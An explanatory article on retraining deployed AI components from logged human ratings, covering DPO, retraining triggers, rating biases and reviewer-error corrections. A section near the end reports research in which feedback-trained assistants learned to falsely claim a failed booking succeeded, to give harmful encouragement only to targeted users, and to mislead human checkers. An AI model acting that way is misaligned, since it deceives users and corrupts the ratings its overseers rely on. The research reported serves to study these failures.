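# Retraining deployed AI components from human-rated logs, and deciding when to start a new cycle

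## How a deployed component is retrained from its own logs

Companies that run AI systems usually log what users asked and what the system answered, and some also use these logs for training. Users, hired reviewers or other models label some of the logged answers right or wrong, and engineers turn those labels into training examples for the next version of the system, which then produces its own log. One full round of logging, labelling, building a training set, retraining, testing and releasing is a feedback cycle. Engineers also use "data flywheel" and "continuous training" to mean much the same thing.

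Teams usually retrain a component rather than the whole product. A component is one trainable part of the system, such as the model that routes a question, finds documents or writes the answer. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that drafts replies for human support staff. Separate models retrieve documents, rank them and write the draft, and each gets its own training data from the same support cases. Components can also share weights. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot on a public website that uses one language model to decide whether to search the web, write the search query and compose the reply. A code in the input sets which of these roles the model performs.

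Suppose a support assistant for a chain of clothes shops answers 10,000 questions a day and gets 4% of them wrong, which makes 400 wrong answers a day. The operator doesn't know which 400 they are, because in the log they look just like the 9,600 correct answers.

### One wrong answer, from log to release

A customer asks the invented assistant whether a sale coat bought at a branch can be returned for a refund. The retrieval component finds the right page, which allows refunds on sale items ordered online but only exchanges on those bought at a branch. The writing component mixes up the two rules and wrongly says the coat can be refunded.

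A usable log entry for this exchange holds the customer's question and the conversation before it, the retrieved page, the exact text of the answer, the time, and the version number of every component involved. Without the page, nobody can tell later whether retrieval or writing failed. The entry also has a field for a rating, meaning a recorded human verdict such as a thumbs-down, but this field is usually empty. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, found that users had rated fewer than one in twenty of BlenderBot 3's messages. The entry also needs an identifier so that the operator can attach later outcomes, such as the branch refusing the refund two days later and the customer complaining. At Airbnb, support staff also record which of two drafts is better, whether they used one and why, whether the retrieved documents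 were relevant, and what knowledge was missing.

Next, a judge decides whether the answer is right or wrong. Here the judge is a reviewer, who looks at the entry because of the complaint, checks it against the returns page, marks it wrong and writes the correct answer. If the corrected example passes a filter, it joins others in a training set. Airbnb's filter, a language model, removed 14.3% of the examples meant for retrieval and ranking and 34.5% of those meant for the writing model. Engineers hold back some examples for testing and train on the rest, which makes the false promise less likely and the correct answer more likely.

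The same weights also produce the 9,600 correct answers, and training can make those answers worse. A retrained version must therefore pass a set of tests, called the release gate, before it replaces the current one. Google Cloud's *MLOps* guide recommends comparing the new version with the current model on held-out data, checking that its quality is consistent across segments of the data, and then trying it on live traffic. It also recommends keeping a pointer to the previous model so that the operator can go back to it. If the new version passes, it answers the next question about a sale coat, and the log records the new version number with that answer.

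A retraining cycle at Airbnb used to take three months, with annotators working offline on old logs. It shrank to weeks when forty support staff annotated more than 5,000 cases during their normal work. The share of relevant documents among the top 75 retrieved rose from 63.4% to 70.8%, and a helpfulness score for the written drafts rose from 0.658 to 0.713. Models trained on the old offline annotations reached 67.0% and 0.691 on the same test, so the slower process could have produced roughly half of each gain.

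### Methods for changing the weights

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The model receives an input together with the answer it should have given, and training raises the probability of that answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Every example needs a correct answer, so the method can't use a thumbs-down that comes without a correction. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts this method at the start of a chat model's training, where it teaches format and instruction-following. Preference methods come afterwards and handle qualities that are hard to specify.

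A preference pair is two answers to the same input, one of them marked as better. For the coat, the reviewer's text is the better answer and the false promise the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, introduced a way to train on such pairs directly, with this loss:

loss = −log σ( r(better) − r(worse) ), where r(y) = β · log( p_new(y) / p_old(y) )

p_new(y) is the probability the model in training gives answer y, p_old(y) is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, β is a constant the engineer sets, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The two models are identical at the start, so both r values are zero. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the r values. The loss depends only on that gap, so the probabilities of both answers may rise or fall together.

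Reinforcement learning takes more steps than DPO because it needs a separate reward model. Engineers first train this model on human judgements so that it can score new outputs. The component then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model can score answers that no human has read, but it can also be wrong, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect the result.

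Any of these methods can train an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original model stays fixed. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the most common kind. A 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix has 16 million entries. A rank-8 LoRA adapter for that matrix is the product of two smaller matrices, 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, which have 64,000 entries in total. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three. An operator can undo a release by removing the adapter, since the original model has not changed.

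On-policy data comes from the model version being trained or, in the looser definition of *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), from a recent checkpoint of it. Logs go off-policy as soon as a new version replaces the old one, which can matter a good deal. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human corrections of translations by Amazon's older systems could improve a stronger new model. The corrections fixed real faults of style, but overall they were often worse than what the new model already wrote. Standard DPO on these pairs changed the share of texts passing all seven quality checks by −0.4 percentage points for Hindi and −0.2 for Turkish, which is within the noise. A modified loss raised the share by 14.9 points for Hindi and 4.6 for Turkish. It lowers the probability of both the old translation and its correction, penalises any loss of probability for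 the new model's own translation, and limits the change at every token. The old log was therefore still useful, although the Hindi gain came with a fall of 5.4 points on the accuracy check.

*CroCo* (2026) also supports training a model on its own outputs. Preference pairs from those outputs helped in 10 of 14 settings, while pairs from a different model gained at most 1.7 points over the baseline and often nothing. The best source can vary by model, however. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), Llama-3 gained more from its own outputs, Phi-2 gained more from outside data, and Zephyr did better on its own outputs only after a round on outside data. A component already in service has normally had a lot of preference training, so it will probably respond more like Llama-3.

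### Four ways a cycle can start

A trigger rule determines whether to start a new feedback cycle. *Modyn*, an open-source system for running such cycles (Böther, Robroek and colleagues, 2023), defines the rule as a function that takes each incoming example, and the whole history if needed, and returns yes or no. In many companies, a person still makes this decision by judgment. Automatic rules fall into four kinds.

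The simplest way to decide when to retrain is to follow a fixed schedule. The shop, for example, retrains its assistant on the first of every month. Everybody can plan for this, but the shop pays for retraining even when little has changed, and has to wait for the next date when the assistant is doing badly. The right interval also depends on how quickly conditions change. Böther and colleagues cite the food delivery platform GrubHub, where purchases rose by 20% when the recommendation model was retrained daily instead of weekly.

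A cycle can instead start when measured quality falls. Reviewers carefully judge an audit sample, drawn at random from all traffic, and retraining begins when the error rate rises from 4% past a chosen limit. This limits spending on retraining to times when quality has fallen, but it requires steady measurement, and customers have already received the bad answers by the time the error rate rises. Google Cloud and Böther and colleagues also list a variant triggered by drift, a change over time in the inputs or in which output is correct for them. Changes in the inputs can be detected before anyone has judged an answer, but they don't necessarily make the answers worse.

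A rule based on the amount of new data starts a cycle once enough judged examples have accumulated. Suppose the shop sets a hypothetical threshold of 4,000 corrected errors. At 400 errors a day, reaching it takes at least ten days, or a hundred if reviewers find only one error in ten. If the error rate halves, the wait doubles, which sensibly delays retraining when there are fewer errors to fix. A rule that counts all ratings lacks this delay, and will start cycles more often in the Christmas rush simply because more people are asking questions.

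In continuous retraining, each cycle begins as soon as the last one ends. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* new versions of Cursor's coding model as often as every five hours, which keeps the data almost fully on-policy. Each cycle still trains on a batch of data. Böther and colleagues consider it impractical to start a new training run for every new example, because each new model has to go through expensive checks before release.

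### Fixes that leave the weights alone

The operator can fix many errors without a retraining cycle by changing the prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every question. In the coat example, adding a line that tells the model to check where the customer bought the item might be enough. The change takes effect with the next question, and deleting the line undoes it. But prompts can grow long. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study of AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found some prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, typically in systems that serve outside clients and need many guardrails.

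The document store is the place to fix errors of fact. If the returns page had been out of date, the fix would have been to replace it. Retraining the writing component to give the new rule would leave the old page in place and in effect train the model to disregard its documents. Airbnb's separate flag for missing knowledge helps catch such cases and also supplies training examples for retrieval.

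A user memory has an even narrower effect. BlenderBot 3 stores short notes from a conversation, such as that the user has a black cat, and adds them to the input when they seem relevant. Because these notes are stored outside the weights, they change only that user's answers.

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed mostly prefer these easier changes because fine-tuning takes a lot of work, which has to be repeated when the supplier releases a better base model. That repeated work is relevant to every rule for triggering retraining. Changing models can also disrupt prompts, and some teams keep old models running because their prompts and tests depend on them, but rewriting a prompt takes far less work than retraining. Retraining makes most sense for errors that remain after correcting the document and improving the prompt, and that recur often enough to supply examples.

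### A short history

Retraining a chatbot from its own conversations predates the current chat models. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" that made small talk with paid crowdworkers by choosing from a stock of ready-made replies. A classifier estimated from each person's reaction whether they were satisfied. If it judged that they were, their next message became an example for the bot to imitate. If not, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said instead, and the answer became a different kind of training example. The researchers periodically retrained the bot on all the data.

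Retraining raised the bot's accuracy at picking the correct reply out of 20 from 30.3% to 39.7% when it started with 20,000 conversation examples between humans, but only from 44.7% to 46.3% when it started with 131,000. Each answer to the bot's question improved accuracy about as much as three messages from satisfied users. Fresher answers helped a little, as a bot retrained halfway through collecting them finished 0.4 points ahead of one that collected them all in a single batch. Adding the bot's own replies as targets lowered accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%, even though only replies with a good satisfaction estimate were kept. Imitating the users worked because both sides were chatting. It would suit a shop's support assistant less well, because customers don't talk the way the assistant should.

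BlenderBot 3 extended the plan to public users in August 2022. Adults in the United States could talk to it and mark any message with a thumb up or down, and could give a reason for a thumb down, such as off-topic or nonsensical. Its developers called this continual learning but trained in successive large batches. In a preparatory study with crowdworkers, they compared kinds of feedback on an earlier, smaller model, which gave good responses 33.2% of the time. Training on better final replies raised that to 40.3%, and training on corrections to individual modules, such as a better search query, raised it to 42.0%. Adding good-or-bad ratings to the module corrections raised it to 47.0%. Feedback on the small models also improved the full model, which had 175 billion parameters. This is in some tension with the Amazon result, though a human's better search query probably stays useful longer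 than an edited translation.

A year later, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on BlenderBot 3's public conversations, the users' feedback and extra judgements by paid crowdworkers, who checked that feedback. They then used the reward model to retrain the chatbot, making good replies more probable and bad ones less probable. In this one retraining cycle, the share of good replies rose from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3 to 94.4% for its successor, BlenderBot 3x.

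Such loops are still uncommon in 2026. Of the 20 deployed systems that Pan and colleagues studied in 2025, 14 used models whose weights the teams had never tuned, five used supervised fine-tuning at least some of the time, and one used reinforcement learning. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a loop at Meta, which feeds annotated production traffic into each new version of its social chat models.

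## What a human rating says about an answer

Suppose the customer with the sale coat gives a thumbs-up to the assistant's answer, which falsely promised a refund. The customer won't find out that it was false until the branch refuses. The correct answer would have been unwelcome and might have earned a thumbs-down. An operator who treated these ratings as measures of accuracy would rank the false answer above the correct one.

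### What each kind of rating records

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records whether one person was pleased at one moment, but not why. Meta trained models to predict thumbs-up in its social chat system, and *CharacterFlywheel* describes the biases they learned. Users often gave no thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question, but gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so the models learned to score long answers higher than questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, among the thanks and goodbyes, which rewards flattery. And because the ratio of positive to negative labels differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, a model could predict the label by recognising the use, regardless of the answer's quality.

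Star ratings allow for degrees, but people use the scale differently. One customer gives an adequate answer three stars and another gives it five, so the average partly depends on who rated.

A written correction records what the answer should have been, so supervised fine-tuning can use it directly. It takes the most effort to give, and its accuracy depends on what the writer knows. A customer who writes that sale items are refundable may be remembering last year's policy. A correction to an old model's output can also be worse than a newer model's first attempt, as Amazon's old translations showed.

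Reviewers who choose between two answers don't have to decide what three stars means, but their choice records only which answer they preferred. If both answers falsely promise a refund, the reviewer still has to pick one, and the politer one enters the training set as the better answer. The form needs a "both wrong" option to prevent this.

Implicit feedback is a judgment of an answer that the operator infers from what the user does or says next, such as rephrasing the question, clicking a link or leaving. It takes no extra effort from the user and covers far more conversations than ratings do, but it is hard to interpret. For example, a customer who closes the chat may have got the answer or given up.

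None of these helps when the rater can't see the outcome. *RLHS* (2025) compared training on immediate feedback with training on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next. Training on immediate feedback produced higher satisfaction at the time, but lower ratings in hindsight and less real benefit to the user. A shop can get some hindsight with little effort by asking for the rating a week later, or by adding later outcomes, such as a refused refund, to the logged answer.

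### How the form changes the feedback

How a product asks for feedback also affects what people report. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with eBay to inspect 40 products with generative AI features, eight of which had no way to give feedback. The others almost always invited negative feedback, but invited positive feedback less often or in less detail. Some asked for both on the web but only for complaints on a phone. A shop with such a form would see more complaints from phone users even if phone and web users got equally good answers.

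The users in the test readily used the thumbs to rate an unhelpful answer. When the problem seemed more serious, such as harmful content, some instead looked for a way to report it or reach customer support, so an operator who collects only thumb ratings may miss some of the worst errors. Even when the screen showed only one generated item, users disagreed about whether the thumbs rated that item or the whole feature. A five-star scale was no clearer, and one user complained of "too many shades of gray".

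A list of preset reasons makes a thumbs-down more informative if people understand the list. Staff found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", and most users were unsure whether they could pick several reasons or assumed they couldn't. Specific options such as "Left out important info" interested users more than the vague "Not what I was looking for". Frik and colleagues recommend labelled thumbs, with a separate way to report problems. This seems sensible, but their users were imagining problems in a mock-up, and nobody tested whether the new form yields better training data.

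### Stars against clicks

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) tested star ratings as training data. Users had given 148,000 ratings to 69,412 product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish, and half the titles had five stars. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average scores had no correlation with the users' scores. For example, users gave one star to a title for bean seeds that the experts scored at 4.66. Users may have been rating the product, its picture or the purchase rather than the translation.

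Weighting each logged translation by its star rating did not improve the translation model, and randomly shuffling the stars gave the same result. Training on all the logged translations and ignoring the stars raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 28.4 to 34.5. Training only on five-star translations raised it to 34.4, so the improvement came from training on product titles, not from the ratings.

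Clicks were more useful. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the words in the title that matched the search. This reward barely changed BLEU, which was 34.5 with it and 34.4 without it, but raised a score for using shoppers' own search words from 63.2 to 68.1. A click had a fairly clear meaning because the shopper was trying to find something. The improvement was mainly in what the reward measured.

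### What users say next

In open conversation, an operator can look at whether the user replies, how long the reply is and what mood it conveys. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried such signals on 3.1 million chatbot messages from the public BlenderBot deployment. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict which messages would receive it. The chatbot then generated 20 candidate replies, and the classifier selected one.

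Choosing messages likely to get any reply, including an angry one, raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5% and of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, and crowdworkers liked the results no better than the baseline. Crowdworkers most liked the messages chosen to get replies of at least 20 words, preferring them to the baseline by 12 percentage points, but this method raised the share of unfriendly messages by just as much. They preferred messages chosen to get joyful replies of at least five words by 9.5 points, and this method cut the share of controversial messages to 8.5%. Pang and colleagues note that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects. Reply length is an even worse guide for a support assistant, because a customer who gets a good answer has no reason to write back.

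The content of a user's next message is probably more informative than its length. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public sets of logs. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in return for their conversations, and LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. In 109 conversations, the researchers labelled each user message after the first as positive feedback, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, or asking for something missing.

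Most feedback was negative, and feedback became more common as conversations went on. It appeared in 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat and 43 of 74 in LMSYS. From the fifth message on, it appeared in 85 of 86 messages in WildChat and 24 of 25 in LMSYS. These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary traffic. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier collection of feedback examples, and a user who is satisfied with the first answer may never send a second message. Counting every rephrased request as a complaint also raises the rates.

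Positive feedback was rare and did not always mean the answer was good. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than random ones. In many of them, users were trying to get a model to break its safety rules, and they praised it when it did to encourage it.

Liu and colleagues then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. One method used the logged answers, making those that drew praise more probable and those that drew complaints less so. For the others, a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote new answers, in one case with the user's complaint in view. MT-Bench has 80 short test questions, while WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat logs:

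| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Logged answers with praise or complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random questions | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to questions that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

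Much of the gain came from the stronger model's answers, since training on random questions worked well without any feedback. Showing that model the complaint helped on the short questions and hurt on the long ones, where Vicuna ended below its starting point. Training on LMSYS logs had the same effect on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess what users leave unsaid follows clear instructions less closely. For example, if a customer asks a shop's assistant whether a coat can be returned and only then mentions buying it at a branch, training the assistant to answer the first question with the branch rule could easily teach it to assume that other customers also bought at a branch.

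Poor detection may also explain part of the result. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in the larger logs. On the fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback messages, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Trained reviewers can check an answer against the returns page, so they should do better than customers, but they also make mistakes. Suppose the invented shop's reviewers catch 60% of wrong answers and wrongly flag 5% of right ones. If they review all 10,000 answers from one day, of which 4% are wrong, the result looks like this:

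| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Right answers | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 720 | 9,280 | 10,000 |

The reviewers flag 720 of the 10,000 answers (7.2%), and only a third of those flags are correct. They flag 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, but right answers are so much more common that twice as many of them are flagged. Training the assistant to avoid all 720 flagged answers would mostly train it against right answers.

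The shop can still recover the true error rate if it knows how often the reviewers err. Call the true error rate t, the catch rate c and the false-flag rate f. Then:

flag rate = c · t + f · (1 − t)

t = (flag rate − f) / (c − f) = (0.072 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.04

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and has since been applied to AI evaluation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form, under the assumption that the judge does better than random guessing (c > f). The result becomes unstable when c and f are close (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). Even a perfect estimate gives only the rate and doesn't identify which 240 of the shop's 720 flags are real.

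The flag rate also changes by only 0.55 percentage points for each point of change in the true error rate, according to the formula. If a new version of the assistant halved its errors to 2%, flags would fall from 7.2% to 6.1%, and a manager who watched only the flags would think the release had achieved little.

To use the correction, the shop has to estimate c and f from a calibration set of answers that have both an ordinary verdict and a careful one that it treats as the truth. Small mistakes in these estimates matter. If f is really 5% but the shop believes it is 4%, the corrected error rate is 5.7%, and if the shop believes it is 6%, the corrected rate is 2.2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. With a calibration set of 2,500 random answers, about 100 of them wrong, the shop's estimated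 error rate of 4% would have a margin of about 1.9 points either way.

But those 2,500 careful verdicts are a random sample of the traffic, so counting the errors in them gives an estimate of the error rate with a margin of about 0.8 points. For a single day, the shop would do better to skip the correction. The correction becomes worthwhile when one calibration set is used for many days of cheap verdicts, which works only as long as c and f stay the same.

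### Agreement between reviewers

Many teams have no careful verdicts to compare with, so they check whether reviewers agree with one another. Raw agreement can be very misleading when most answers are right. Two of the shop's reviewers, working independently with the error rates above, would agree on 89% of answers. But each passes about 93% of everything, so they would agree on 86.6% even if they flagged answers at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

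kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.8896 − 0.8664) / (1 − 0.8664) = 0.17

Kappa measures agreement between raters, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. Liu and colleagues reached 0.70 when deciding whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 when choosing among the detailed categories. Kreutzer and colleagues used a version of kappa for more than two raters and measured only 0.12 among experts giving stars to translations. Agreement was higher, at 0.45, when other experts only had to agree or disagree with a user's rating. Yes-or-no questions seem easier to answer consistently, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

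High agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right. Two people working from the same outdated returns page will agree and both be wrong.

Still, a second review can remove most of the false alarms. A second reviewer who independently checks the 720 flagged answers will confirm 144 of the 240 real errors and 24 of the 480 false alarms. This raises the share of correct flags from 33% to 86%, but the shop loses 96 real errors that the first reviewer had caught. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because an ambiguous policy tends to confuse both reviewers in the same way.

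### Models as judges

A model judge is a language model that takes the question, the answer and grading instructions as input and returns a verdict. It is cheap enough to run on all 10,000 answers each day. It has its own catch rate and false-flag rate, so the same arithmetic applies to its verdicts.

A model judge's reliability depends a lot on the question it is asked. When Pang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two chatbot replies was better, its choices often differed from the experts'. On simpler questions, such as whether a reply was off-topic, it matched them more than 90% of the time. Newer models are much stronger, but a judge built on a good model can still be poor.

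*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case in an agent that takes food and drink orders. The paper compares the agent's automated quality check with a close human reading of test conversations. In one batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. In another batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects. The judge's written notes had described many problems of this kind. Across 220 conversations, 114 notes were about the shopping cart or the order confirmation, but the grading form had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice, and the final pass-or-fail check didn't use those scores.

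Better wiring, unlike any statistical correction, would have fixed much of this. A check that flags nothing has a catch rate and a false-flag rate of zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

### Training a model to raise its own ratings

The correction assumes that reviewers' error rate stays constant, but training can change it. A rating partly reflects quality, but also other things, such as a confident tone or a pleasant goodbye. Training makes whatever earned high ratings more common, and tone is often easier to improve than accuracy.

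In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check answers from a model before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences. The model got no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming.

Suppose the same happened at the shop, and the reviewers' catch rate fell from 60% to 40% while the true error rate stayed at 4%. They would flag 6.4% of answers. The correction, still using the old catch rate, would give an error rate of 2.5%. The shop would report that errors had fallen by more than a third, even though the error rate hadn't changed.

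The problem can get much worse over repeated rounds. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in a loop much like a feedback cycle. In each round, the latest version talked to simulated users, another language model supplied their ratings, and the researchers trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations. In one scenario, the assistant tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. Admitting it tended to bring a negative rating. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

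The behaviour could also be limited to certain users. In a scenario about personal problems, some simulated users approved of harmful encouragement. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from the information it had about them, and gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sound advice. Average scores are unlikely to reveal this, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly showed little change.

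Obvious fixes only partly worked. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking scenario the assistant switched from lying to steering users away from booking, which is harder to spot. Williams and colleagues used no real users and chose scenarios that reward bad behaviour, so their results show what can happen but not how common it is.

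Meta has since run a milder version with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would get a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages did. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts.

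The researchers then trained the chatbot to score higher. When they gave hearts a large weight, users left 28% more of them, but a separate helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. A smaller weight increased hearts by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness by 4%. The reward model still correctly predicted whether hearts would rise or fall, but a rise in hearts no longer meant that the chatbot was more helpful.

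Cursor is more optimistic about live feedback, arguing that people trying to get work done are harder to fool than a benchmark and that each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. This is plausible for code, which a programmer can run, but less convincing when users can't check the answer or simply like what they hear. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with Claude that had the potential to disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people's evaluations of an ordinary assistant and deliberately flattering versions did not differ significantly, although in a separate test under pressure the ordinary one was right 59.6% of the time and the most flattering one 8.7%. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also contributed to the overly flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI reported in 2025.

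In *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta stopped using predicted thumbs ratings as a direct training target and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. The shop could treat its customers' thumbs ratings the same way. It should also keep the audit sample out of training, so that at least one measure of quality is not a training target.

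## Which answers get rated, and which rated answers are used for training

Even accurate ratings would misrepresent the quality of the answers, because most users never rate and those who do are not typical. Suppose the invented shop's customers rate 5% of wrong answers and 0.5% of right ones, and always rate correctly. The shop then gets 20 thumbs-down and 48 thumbs-up a day. Of these 68 rated answers, 29% are wrong, compared with 4% of all answers. This is selection bias, because an answer's chance of being rated depends on its quality, which is what the shop wants to measure.

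Voluntary ratings make the shop's assistant look worse than it is, but they made songs on Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service look more popular than they were. In 2006, researchers working with LaunchCast collected ratings of randomly chosen songs, a study described in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012). *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) compares these with the ratings that 2,361 of the same users had given to songs they chose themselves. Five stars was the second most common rating for self-chosen songs, after one star, but high ratings were rare for the random songs.

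### Weighting the ratings

If the shop knows how likely customers are to rate each kind of answer, it can correct the bias by weighting each rating by one over that chance:

| | Answers | Chance of a rating | Ratings | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong | 400 | 5% | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Right | 9,600 | 0.5% | 48 | 200 | 9,600 |

The weighted ratings give 400 wrong answers out of 10,000, which matches the true rate of 4%. This method is called inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is an answer's chance of entering the sample. If the shop knew the two propensities, a single day's 68 free ratings would estimate the error rate to within about 1.7 percentage points either way, roughly as precise as a careful review of 500 randomly chosen answers.

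The error rate usually can't be worked out from ratings alone. The shop knows that customers rated 20 wrong answers and 48 right ones, but it doesn't know the error rate or how likely customers are to rate each kind of answer. The shop would get the same counts if 2% of answers were wrong and customers rated 10% of those and 0.49% of the right ones, or if 20% were wrong and customers rated 1% of those and 0.6% of the right ones.

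Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, measured this effect using a public set of answers that GPT-4 had already scored. They hid the scores and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating when an answer was bad. By GPT-4's scores, 62% of the answers were good, but only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive. Weighting the ratings by each topic's response rate raised the estimated share of good answers only to 38%, because dissatisfied users still rated more often within each topic. Adding rough assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users rate raised the estimate to 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72%.

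The assumptions can also make the estimate worse. When unhappy users were no more likely to rate than other users, topic weighting was almost exact, while the model with assumptions was off by 12.5 points. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the assumptions from an operator's own counts, using a shortcut that supposes about half of all answers are good. With the shop's 20 thumbs-down and 48 thumbs-up, this shortcut implies that customers rate 0.4% of wrong answers and 0.96% of right ones. The estimated error rate would then start at 50% because the shortcut assumes it, and the ratings would not change it. The shortcut is a poor fit for an assistant that is right 96% of the time.

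The shop can instead use an audit sample to estimate how likely customers are to rate an answer. If the audit suggests 400 wrong answers a day and customers give 20 thumbs-down a day, customers rate about 5% of wrong answers. The shop can then use the ratings to track answer quality between audits, as long as customers' rating habits don't change. A new feedback form or a week of late deliveries could easily change them.

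Weighting also fails when some answers have almost no chance of being rated. Suppose customers don't notice 100 of the 400 daily errors at the time, and rate only 0.1% of those. The shop would get one such rating every ten days, with a weight of 1,000. Leaving aside other random variation, its estimated error rate would be 3% on nine days and 13% on the tenth. These estimates average to the correct 4%, but each daily estimate is wrong. If customers never rate these errors, the estimate stays at 3%, and no weight can correct it.

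### The chance that an answer was shown

A customer can rate an answer only if the assistant gives it. The chance that a particular answer appears in the log with a rating is therefore the chance that the assistant gives it multiplied by the chance that the customer then rates it. The shop can record the first chance when the model answers, because it depends on the model, but has to estimate the second, which depends on customers.

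This matters when the shop uses an old version's log to judge a new version. Suppose 100 customers ask about the sale coat, and the current version wrongly promises a refund 80 times and correctly offers an exchange 20 times. A new version would give the correct answer 80% of the time. The log has only 20 examples of the answer the new version would usually give, so each one has to count for more.

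Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, start from this estimate:

estimated share right = (1/n) · Σ rᵢ · p_new(yᵢ | xᵢ) / p_old(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of logged answers, xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is the old version's answer, and rᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The fraction is the new version's chance of giving that answer divided by the old version's chance. In the coat example, each correct answer gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the estimate is 20 × 4 / 100 = 80%, which is correct. The example assumes that a judge has checked all 100 answers. If ratings were voluntary, the shop would also have to divide each weight by the chance that the answer was rated.

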